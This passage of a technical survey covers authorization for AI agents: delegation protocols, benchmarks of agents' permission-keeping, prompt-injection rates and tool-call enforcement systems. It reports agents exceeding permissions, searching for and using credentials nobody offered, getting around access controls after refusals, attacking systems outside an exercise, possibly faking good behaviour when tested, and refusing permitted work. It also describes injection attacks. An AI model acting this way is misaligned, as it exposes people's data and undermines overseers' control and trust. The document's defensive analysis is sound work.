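Hiding the key doesn't stop an agent from misusing it, however. If the broker carries out whatever the agent requests, a misled agent can still read the wrong records through it. In their comparison of existing systems, Yu and colleagues found that some credential proxies keep the secret safe from a compromised agent, but none of them ties the user's approval to a particular operation. Their own protocol, SUDP, does both:

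1. The agent proposes one exact operation, such as sending summary S to Alice.
2. The user reviews it on a device she trusts, which signs a fingerprint of the operation together with a one-time value.
3. The broker checks that the signature matches the operation and that nobody has used the approval before.
4. The broker makes the call and returns the result to the agent.

This approval can't be used to send the summary to Bob, unlike the general right to send mail in Zhou and Zhang's example. It also carries a key that unlocks the stored credential, so a thief who copies the broker's disk can't use the credential.

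Yu and colleagues set out seven security properties for such a system and proved that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, which requires special hardware, is that an attacker who can read the broker's memory during a call learns nothing. The software adds less than a millisecond per call, but having a person read and approve each operation adds far more. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply.

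*Agent Authenticator* (2026) asks for a signature only when an action is on a list that requires one. MiniScope, which Zhou and Zhang also describe, uses an intermediary that holds the credentials for a whole session and selects the permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Both approaches involve the user less often but rely more on whoever writes the list or plan.

### What a valid token proves

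A valid token shows that someone granted access, but not that they wanted the agent to use it for this particular request. The token passes every check even when the agent has confused two names or followed instructions injected into text it read.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the service more information through three linked tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, for how long and, optionally, for what purpose.

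In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal therefore treats the agent as the doctor and opens the full record, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its recommendation on part of the evidence, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the agent's token had included this limit, the portal could have requested that a person watch the video.

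South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as "these two folders", from limits on tasks, such as "draft the financial report". Ordinary software can enforce a limit on folders exactly, but it can't reliably tell whether opening a file serves the report. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to be the only barrier. They propose that a language model translate the user's wishes into rules about resources, which the user then checks. For example, a user might write that the agent may work on one project's folders but not on financial ones. The resulting rules can keep the agent out of the finance folder, but they don't control what it does with a project file after opening it.

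### The agent's own identity or the user's

The simplest way to give an agent a user's rights is to let it log in as her. The agent then can't see more than she can, and the leave server applies its existing permissions. The company also doesn't have to create, maintain and eventually delete separate accounts for agents. An agent with its own account can easily become another over-powerful service account. As Microsoft describes it, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role for a trial, the agent's job expands to fixing the problems it finds, and the team adds write access without reconsidering the role.

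An agent that uses a clerk's login gets rights it doesn't need, and the log records its actions under her name. An administrator may have to lock her out to stop it. Using a person's login also makes little sense for an agent that runs overnight for no particular user. For these reasons, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. The agent keeps the same identity from job to job, but has extra rights only during the job that needs them. Microsoft wants the logs to record the agent, the role it used, the resource and any user it was acting for.

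For work done on behalf of one person, the better answer is to identify both. If $U$ is what the user may do, $A$ the most that the company allows the agent, and $S$ the scope of the token, the service should permit only

$$U \cap A \cap S.$$

Suppose the company allows the agent to read leave balances but not salaries. When the clerk uses it, it can read the balances of the 200 people in her department. When the head of personnel uses it, it can read all 10,000 balances but no salaries, even though the head of personnel is allowed to see them. A token with separate fields for user and agent lets a service check both sets of permissions, but the service still has to carry out the check. Many services don't distinguish between user and agent at all, and according to South, an agent's call often looks the same in the log as the user's own.

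Identifying both the user and the agent doesn't settle which permissions should apply when an agent serves a group. If a clerk and her manager share a chat channel with an agent, an answer drawn from data that only the manager may access also reaches the clerk. South's white paper advises matching the agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, and notes that no popular protocol supports such shared agents. An identity that can be traced across services also reduces privacy, because it lets them build a profile of the user.

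### What NIST and the OpenID Foundation recommend

Official guidance on agent identity is at an early stage. The paper by Booth and colleagues requests advice on a possible NIST project, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link its identity to the person who approves that action. The standards under consideration include OAuth, MCP and SCIM, which automates the creation and deletion of accounts. NIST plans to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

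The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity center, summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI".) The practice guide has not been published yet, so a company can't currently claim to follow a NIST standard for agent identity.

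The OpenID Foundation's white paper, which is not binding, recommends using standard protocols rather than custom ones and banning anonymous access wherever security matters. It also recommends that companies be able to delete an agent's identity from every connected system, because an agent that loses only its current token may keep registrations that let it obtain another.

South considers existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that works inside one organization while its user is present. NIST's project will begin with a similar case, agents that a company runs on its own systems. Booth and colleagues say NIST may address outside agents from untrusted sources later.

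## Experiments on whether agents stay within their permissions

When an agent uses a service account with broad access, only the model's judgement keeps the agent from reading records its user is not allowed to see. Researchers test this judgement by giving an agent access to forbidden data or actions and counting how often it uses them. Some experiments vary the information the model has about permissions. Others add hostile text or an ordinary opportunity to break the rules, such as a key the agent could find and use.

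### Applying a stated rule

Models did badly at staying within their permissions in 2025. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of simulated sales and customer-service work, every model scored near zero on confidentiality awareness. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes OrgAccess, a benchmark of fictional organizations with ranks and permissions, on which even OpenAI's GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted.

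Newer models do better if they have the relevant facts, but they are still unreliable. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair differ in a single fact about permissions, and the model should carry out one and refuse the other. In one pair, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, which call for emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. One version of the memo comes from a verified member of staff, the other from an outsider whose identity the company could not confirm. In other pairs, the difference is whether the user has the necessary right. A model passes a pair only if it gets both requests right, so a model that always refuses or always obeys scores zero.

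Siu and colleagues also varied how much the model knew:

| Information the model received | Both right | Carried out both | Carried out neither | Carried out only the forbidden one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Who wrote each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| The session's permissions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both kinds | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

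With no information about permissions, permitted and forbidden requests look identical to the models, which refused 40% of the forbidden ones. With both kinds of information, they refused 86%. But they completed only 61% to 63% of the permitted requests, regardless of the information they had. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22% of them, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, without mentioning a missing permission, and in 12% it cited a missing permission that the software had never specified. Some failures occurred because the test stopped each run after five turns. Excluding those runs, the models with the most information completed 66.7% of permitted requests.

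Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-5.4 and three others, given both kinds of information, refused at least 98% of forbidden requests but completed only 33% to 61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. Siu and colleagues also inspected four open-source agent programs from the OpenClaw family. None of them gives the model a list of the user's permissions, so the first row of the table is the relevant one for anyone who runs them.

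Sometimes an agent lacks a relevant fact about the data. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. The personnel department has temporarily left a file with pay guidance there, under a harmless title, and the agent shares it too. Only the company's records show that the file is restricted, and the agent cannot see them, so better judgement would probably not have helped.

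A model may also refuse one request for data but release the same data when asked differently. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that refused to give someone other than its owner a social security number from the owner's email. When the request took a different form, the agent disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details. This single case doesn't show how often such disclosures happen. A database permission on the same field would have applied regardless of how the request was worded.

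Telling agents to keep secrets can make them more likely to deceive. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in a simulated workplace where a private message revealed that someone preferred not to work with a colleague called Bob. Almost a third of the agents disclosed this. In a comparison of seven open-weight models, with 140 agents for each version of the instructions, telling agents to respect confidentiality protected this fact, but the share of agents that deceived no one fell from 38% to about 20%. The agents also kept disclosing another fact from the same conversation, that their own employee was unprepared for a task, apparently because they did not regard it as confidential.

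*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes several tasks in which a customer asks a question whose answer sits next to a confidential value, such as the company's estimate of how likely that customer is to leave. The agent has to answer without giving the value or denying that it exists. In one task the company has changed its rule and now shares a risk score with customers, so an agent that always withholds the score fails that task.

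### Overreach without an attacker

An agent may understand its task and still exceed its permissions because extra access looks useful. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of this and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three agent programs at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. The agent could always complete the task without the forbidden action, but nothing blocked that action. In one task, a user asked for a quarterly target from the agent's workspace. An agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

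Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, program and effort. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%), and it barely differed between runs that succeeded at the task and runs that failed. Agents that consulted the user before finishing went beyond their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The researchers did not control which agents asked, so part of this gap may come from the kinds of task that lead agents to ask.

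These figures cover unwanted posts and deletions as well as access to data. They may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance for each task. They used a language model to do the counting, and its judgments on overreach matched a human's in 97 of 100 runs.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. It tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a sufficient permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra detail. Fixed rules, rather than a model, checked for forbidden tool calls. The most capable models made such calls in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed just 27%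 of its tasks, so its low rate is weak evidence of restraint.

Cao and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that would tempt agents to overreach. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut, or if it passed after revision or went to human review. They call the benchmark a stress test and do not present its rates as typical of ordinary use. On 86% of the tasks they analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overreach, so the shortcuts were generally unnecessary. However, a human check of 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70%.

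Agents seem to overreach more when requests are vague. *OverAct* (2026) compared the tools an agent called with the smallest set that would do the job, in 720 test cases and more than 90,000 runs with seven models. Unneeded calls were widespread, and the results broadly fitted the prediction that vaguer requests would lead to more of them. This measure is strict, since the user might have allowed some of the unneeded calls.

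*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on simulated company work and found a persistent trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The trade-off grew as the amount and density of data increased. Each benchmark covers only part of an agent's work, and Lahjouji and Colaco found none that tests an agent across its databases, files, memory and messages under a single privacy policy.

### Prompt injection by the numbers

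Developers now train models to resist injected instructions, and measured resistance has risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of an automated attacker's attempts to plant instructions in outside content, up from an earlier 96.23%. Resistance varies within a model family, however. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol, which implies that about one attack in 35 succeeded.

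Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks, chosen for their strength, on Astra in coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Success included stealing data, destroying it or making an unauthorized payment, so the rate for data theft alone would be lower. An ordinary inbox also contains far fewer attacks this strong.

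Agents can overreach more often under ordinary workplace pressure than under attack. Zhang and colleagues built 87 matched pairs of tasks, one with a malicious injection and the other with ordinary workplace pressure. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressure. Training a model to distrust suspicious text therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

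### Credentials that nobody offered

Laboratories also check whether their own models try to exceed their authorized access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes earlier versions of that model searching for credentials and trying to widen their own permissions. In several cases, according to the card, they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services, source code storage and Anthropic's own API.

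OpenAI looked for similar behavior before releasing Astra. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, using simulated tool results. A monitoring model graded any misconduct. Astra received 34 flags (0.063% of tasks) for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one flagged case, the user wanted Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret token and, without asking, used it to read Slack messages as the service. In another, Astra got around an application's access controls after the application refused its request.

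Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol, but flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra. The counts depend on what the monitoring model detected and how it interpreted the user's instructions.

OpenAI also tested what the models do after they meet a barrier such as an "access denied" error, and Astra again did better. Sol tried to get the same result another way in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

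A separate set of simulated office tasks used unclear instructions and complicated permissions to create opportunities for mistakes. OpenAI ran it with and without a written policy telling the model when to stop and ask for approval:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
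| Data exfiltration (data sent where it should not go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol considerably but did not reduce Astra's data leaks, though Astra without the policy still leaked less than Sol with it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a further reduction in improper actions in simulated workplace tasks for the models released in November. Progress has not been steady, though, as OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

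### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

An agent may make thousands of attempts, however. If each fails with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

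$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 attempts produce five expected failures. The chance of at least one failure passes 50% at 139 attempts and reaches about 99.3% at 1,000 ($1-0.995^{1000}$).

Real attempts are not independent. If failures cluster, the expected number stays at five, but the chance of seeing any can be much lower. In an extreme case, an agent might fail every time on one day in 200 and never on the others. With 1,000 attempts a day, a randomly chosen day would have a 0.5% chance of any failures, but a bad day would have 1,000. Attackers can make clustering worse by reusing an attack that works.

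Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many test runs. After 500 independent runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, more than four times as many as Zhang and colleagues made in their main experiment. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of task tested.

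### When a model suspects a test

All these rates come from staged situations, and models sometimes recognize that. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, Astra's written reasoning indicated that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model's reasoning indicated this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence that the improvement is real, but the exclusion would miss tasks on which a model recognized a possible test without writing it down.

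Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. Transformer, a news outlet, raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass the tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, compares how often Astra and Sol reasoned about faking good behavior. By its count, Astra did so about as often as Sol in one comparison and more often in every other evaluation that OpenAI reported.

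A model that believes it is in a simulation may also take risks it would avoid with real data, which would bias the test in the other direction. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

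Newer models may make such tests harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation.

### Whether to rely on the model's restraint

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, or training a model to act as people intend, the "primary lever" against misconduct. The best argument for this view is that no set of rules can foresee every case. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. She may want it to be able to delete mail on other days, so a permission on the mailbox would not capture what she meant this time. The Slack token is a harder case for rules because it was genuine, so the messaging service had no reason to refuse it. A model that declined to use the token would have prevented the access.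 Training has also brought large gains, such as the fall from 18.8% to 3.4% in the office tasks.

Software checks can't make an agent useful, either. Siu and colleagues calculated that even if a perfect check blocked every forbidden action in their benchmark, the models would get only 63% of pairs right, because they would keep refusing or failing to complete permitted work.

Siu and colleagues conclude that authorization checks belong in the program around the model. Access control is supposed to block unauthorized actions every time, and a model that usually refuses them can't guarantee that. Refusals may change with the wording of a request or the model version. More reasoning did not make them more reliable in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and more capable models overreached more in Cao and colleagues'. A database rule can be wrong, but an administrator can read it, test it and expect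 the same query to get the same answer. The rule also applies whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

This second argument is stronger for any limit that a company can write down as a rule about who may see which records. The personnel department knows which 200 records the clerk may see, so it gains nothing by leaving that decision to a model that is right 86% of the time, or even 99.9%. The agent's restraint matters for decisions the rule doesn't settle, such as whether it needs to open a particular one of those 200 records to answer the clerk's question. A mistake there still invades an employee's privacy, but it can't show the clerk a record she isn't allowed to see.

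## Experiments on checks placed between the agent and its tools

Software can check a tool call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs, but many agent products lack this step. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let a developer choose an agent's tools but by default don't authorize each call. Without that check, an agent with a mail tool can email anyone.

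Researchers have built several systems to fill this gap, each with a different kind of check. AC4A checks the record a call would touch, Progent checks the call's arguments, and MiniScope checks the OAuth scopes the call needs. SEAgent checks the chain of agents and tools that led to the call, and CaMeL and Fides check where the call's data came from. Much of the testing uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads.

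### Adding a calendar event through AC4A

Suppose a user wants an agent to find a free day in June 2026 and add an event on June 29. An ordinary calendar connection would let the agent read, change or delete every entry. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which the user instead grants permissions that each pair an action with a resource, such as "read June 2026". The calendar's resources form a tree, so permission for a month covers all its days.

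In Sharma and Grossman's demonstration, the user has already let the agent read June. The agent then tries to add the event:

1. The agent calls the calendar's function for adding events, with a start time and a duration. AC4A intercepts the call.
2. A function that the calendar's developer supplies translates the call into the permission it needs, which is "create" on June 29, 2026.
3. AC4A takes the active permissions for the same action and subtracts whatever they cover from the need. The user has granted "read" but not "create", so the whole need remains and AC4A refuses the call.
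4. The agent receives an error, and a dashboard shows the user which permission is missing.
5. If the user grants it, the agent can repeat the call. Nothing remains after the subtraction, so AC4A lets the calendar create the event.

AC4A also refused a request to read July, because the permission covered only June.

The same permissions apply when the agent works through the calendar's web page. AC4A covers forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent sees it. An agent with permission to read June sees the June calendar, but the controls for creating an event stay covered. To do this, AC4A needs a file that matches parts of the page to resources, and the match can be coarse. In the sample file for Outlook Calendar, the "New event" button needs permission to create events in any year, presumably because the page doesn't show a date until someone opens the form. So a user who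 wants one event on June 29 would have to grant much more in the browser than through the programming interface.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A refused the forbidden requests in both tests, but the researchers deliberately triggered many of these requests. The tests show that the design works but not how well, because the researchers did not measure attack rates, completed tasks or delay.

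AC4A depends on a correct map from calls to resources. If the developer's function reports that a call reads only January when it reads into mid-February, AC4A checks only for permission to read January and lets the call through. Maps for websites can break whenever a site changes its pages, and anything a map leaves out stays visible to the agent. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these maps AC4A's biggest practical limitation. Permissions also last until the user removes them. If a user lets the agent change a meeting on Tuesday, it can later use the same permission to delete another meeting that day.

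### Progent's rules on calls and arguments

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that set which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages, but only to the user's own account. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The permissions an agent should have can change during a task. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to Slack, which requires more permissions. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Forwarding the inbox would also require more permissions, and the injected instruction reaches the agent in an email, as the legitimate request does.

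Progent has a language model write the initial rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, Progent automatically accepts new rules $P'$ only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. In the example, allowing the agent to read recent mail, post to Slack or mail the outsider would all need approval. A change that restricts Slack messages to the user's own account takes effect at once.

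With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both. In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules. When a careful reviewer checked the initial rules and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

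Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which on their own cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. The user's request often makes clear which tools the agent needs, so an injected instruction that calls for a different tool fails. Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks well. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task permits. Shi and colleagues therefore left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers. When a user installs it as a separate proxy, it can't intercept calls to tools built into the agent.

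Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout the AgentDojo test, so their results mainly show whether it took a harmful action and show little about whether it read too much data. A company worried about payroll data would need stricter rules on reading, which might interrupt more tasks.

### MiniScope and the smallest sufficient scopes

Services that use OAuth already divide access into scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the agent submit a plan listing the calls it intends to make. It works out which scopes the plan needs and asks the user to approve any that the agent lacks. It then checks every call against the approved scopes.

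Finding the smallest set takes some calculation, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope sets $x_v = 1$ if it selects scope $v$ and $x_v = 0$ otherwise, and minimizes

$$\sum_v c_v x_v$$

while requiring the selected scopes to cover every planned call. The cost $c_v$ is the number of operations that the scope permits. Suppose a plan has to read an event and check when a colleague is free. One scope with four operations covers the reading, another with two covers the checking, and a third covers both but permits all 37. MiniScope picks the two narrow scopes, at a cost of 6 instead of 37.

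The number of operations is a crude measure of risk. A scope that permits only deletion gets a lower risk score than one that permits five kinds of reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets have the same score, the calculation can't determine which intrudes less on the user's privacy. A company can assign its own scores, but it then has to decide how much worse deletion is than reading.

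Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. They did not count how many attacks it stopped. They also found that six of the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to outside services requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection offered functions only for reading mail, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete mail.

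MiniScope doesn't protect against misuse within a scope. Once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, injected text can still change the recipient. MiniScope also relies on each service's documentation for the list of calls that a scope permits.

### SEAgent's rules for chains of agents

A tool call can look harmless when it is checked without the steps that led to it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which builds a graph of each transfer of information between users, agents, tools and document stores as the work proceeds. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, what it does and how sensitive that is, and by whether its output is trustworthy and private. One rule forbids any path in the graph from unfiltered outside content to a tool that makes moderately or highly sensitive changes.

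SEAgent can catch a confused deputy. In one demonstration, an untrusted search agent asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door. A check of the trusted agent's rights would allow this, but SEAgent blocks the request because it started with an untrusted agent. The demonstration covers a single case because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks.

There is more evidence that SEAgent blocks injected instructions. On the InjecAgent benchmark, extended for the study to include poisoned document stores, attacks against an unprotected agent succeeded in 7% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of attack. On AgentDojo, 39.1% succeeded. With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on either benchmark.

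Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks. They compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in isolation under its own model. The table gives the share of tool calls and arguments that were correct:

| Tools needed | Unprotected agent | SEAgent | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 37.3% |
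| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 37.3% |

SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent in two comparisons and worse in one, so much of the difference may be chance. It took about as long to run as the unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT took two to four times as long. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and tasks that had taken about two seconds took three to six.

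SEAgent wrongly stopped two tasks on API-Bank in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also remove the protection against instructions planted there.

SEAgent depends on accurate labels and sufficiently broad rules. It allows any action that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule can let a harmful action through. Progent blocks unmatched actions, so a forgotten rule there interrupts the agent's work instead. Ji and colleagues also tested cooperating agents on travel and mortgage tasks, but without active rules, so that test can't show how often the rules would interrupt legitimate teamwork.

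### Following a value through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls an agent by tracking its data. As Zhou and Zhang explain, it separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan, to record which values depend on which others. Suppose the personnel clerk asks an agent to send an employee's leave statement to her insurer, using the address in the insurer's letter:

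1. A planning model, which sees only the clerk's request, writes a short program. The program will open the letter, extract the address, fetch the statement and send it.
2. The interpreter opens the letter and records that its text came from outside the company. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the letter.
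4. The interpreter fetches the leave statement and records that it came from the personnel database.
5. Before sending the statement, the interpreter checks the company's rule for mail. In this example, confidential data may go only to addresses that the clerk typed or that appear in the company directory. The address came from the letter, so the interpreter refuses the call.

An honest insurer's address would fail the same test, and the clerk would have to confirm it, because the refusal doesn't depend on whether the address looks suspicious.

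A fixed plan alone does not fully protect an agent, because untrusted data can still fill in the plan's details. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID number from a recent message. Hostile text in the message changed the number, and the agent gave access to someone else without departing from its plan. A rule against using ID numbers from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's real request.

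### How Fides lets the agent look

CaMeL struggles with requests such as "do what is on my to-do list", because nobody can plan the steps before reading the list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a more flexible system, Fides, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Fides also hides untrusted data from the planning model, but the model can choose to open it. If it does, Fides then treats the model's decisions as untrusted and restricts its actions. The planning model can also use a separate model without tools to extract an answer in a fixed format, such as a date.

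Fides labels data with the people who may read it. If $R(x)$ and $R(y)$ are the permitted readers of two documents, then only people who may read both can read a summary $z$ drawn from them:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Suppose the clerk and the head of personnel may read a pay file, and the head of personnel and the company doctor may read a medical file. Only the head of personnel may then read a summary of both files.

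Before data is sent, Fides can require either that every recipient is allowed to read it or that the decision to send it was based only on trusted data. With rules like these, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement.

Fides's guarantee depends on correct labels and on tools that behave as described, and it doesn't cover the model's own mistakes. If all the data is trusted and the model confuses two employees, Fides can let it send the wrong person's record.

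### Who writes the rules

AC4A, SEAgent and Fides need someone who knows each application to map its calls or label its data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policy writing error-prone in its critique of Progent. A language model can do the job faster, but not always well. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the full list of scopes and asked them to choose the smallest set that would suffice for the task. GPT-5's choices permitted 3% to 12% more operations on average than MiniScope's, and those of Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, permitted 28% to 119% more. Some choices were too narrow for the task. The models did worst where scopes overlapped heavily, as in Google Calendar and Gmail.

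Progent's results were better. Fewer than 5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with each of the rule-writing models that Shi and colleagues tried. The two findings are compatible because rules that are somewhat too broad still stop an attack unless it needs one of the extra permissions. Such rules protect private data less well, since an agent may read a folder it doesn't need even when no one is attacking.

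A model that writes rules is more vulnerable once it has read untrusted text. According to the critique of Progent, hostile text in a tool's output could make an update loosen the rules. Progent's solver now detects every update that loosens them, but this helps only if someone then refuses the update. When Shi and colleagues aimed attacks at the update process and approved every change, their success rate rose only slightly. AC4A has an optional "YOLO" mode in which a model grants any missing permission without asking. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

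A company can limit the damage by writing a few fixed rules itself. Progent applies these before the rules the model writes, so if the company forbids access to the payroll table, no later update can allow it. This arrangement seems best for restricted data, because the company usually knows which tables are sensitive even when it can't predict an agent's tasks.

### How often the user has to approve

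Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and reported confirmation rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user. For a simulated security-conscious user, approving whole scopes required about a quarter as many confirmations as approving each operation. A user who clicks "always allow" every time soon stops seeing requests, because the agent then has every permission it regularly uses.

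In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. This percentage isn't comparable with MiniScope's figures because one task can involve several rule changes. Neither study measured whether users stopped reading the approval requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated their users, and Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness when they reported a perfect result with manual approval. NIST's warning about people who approve by reflex applies to both systems.

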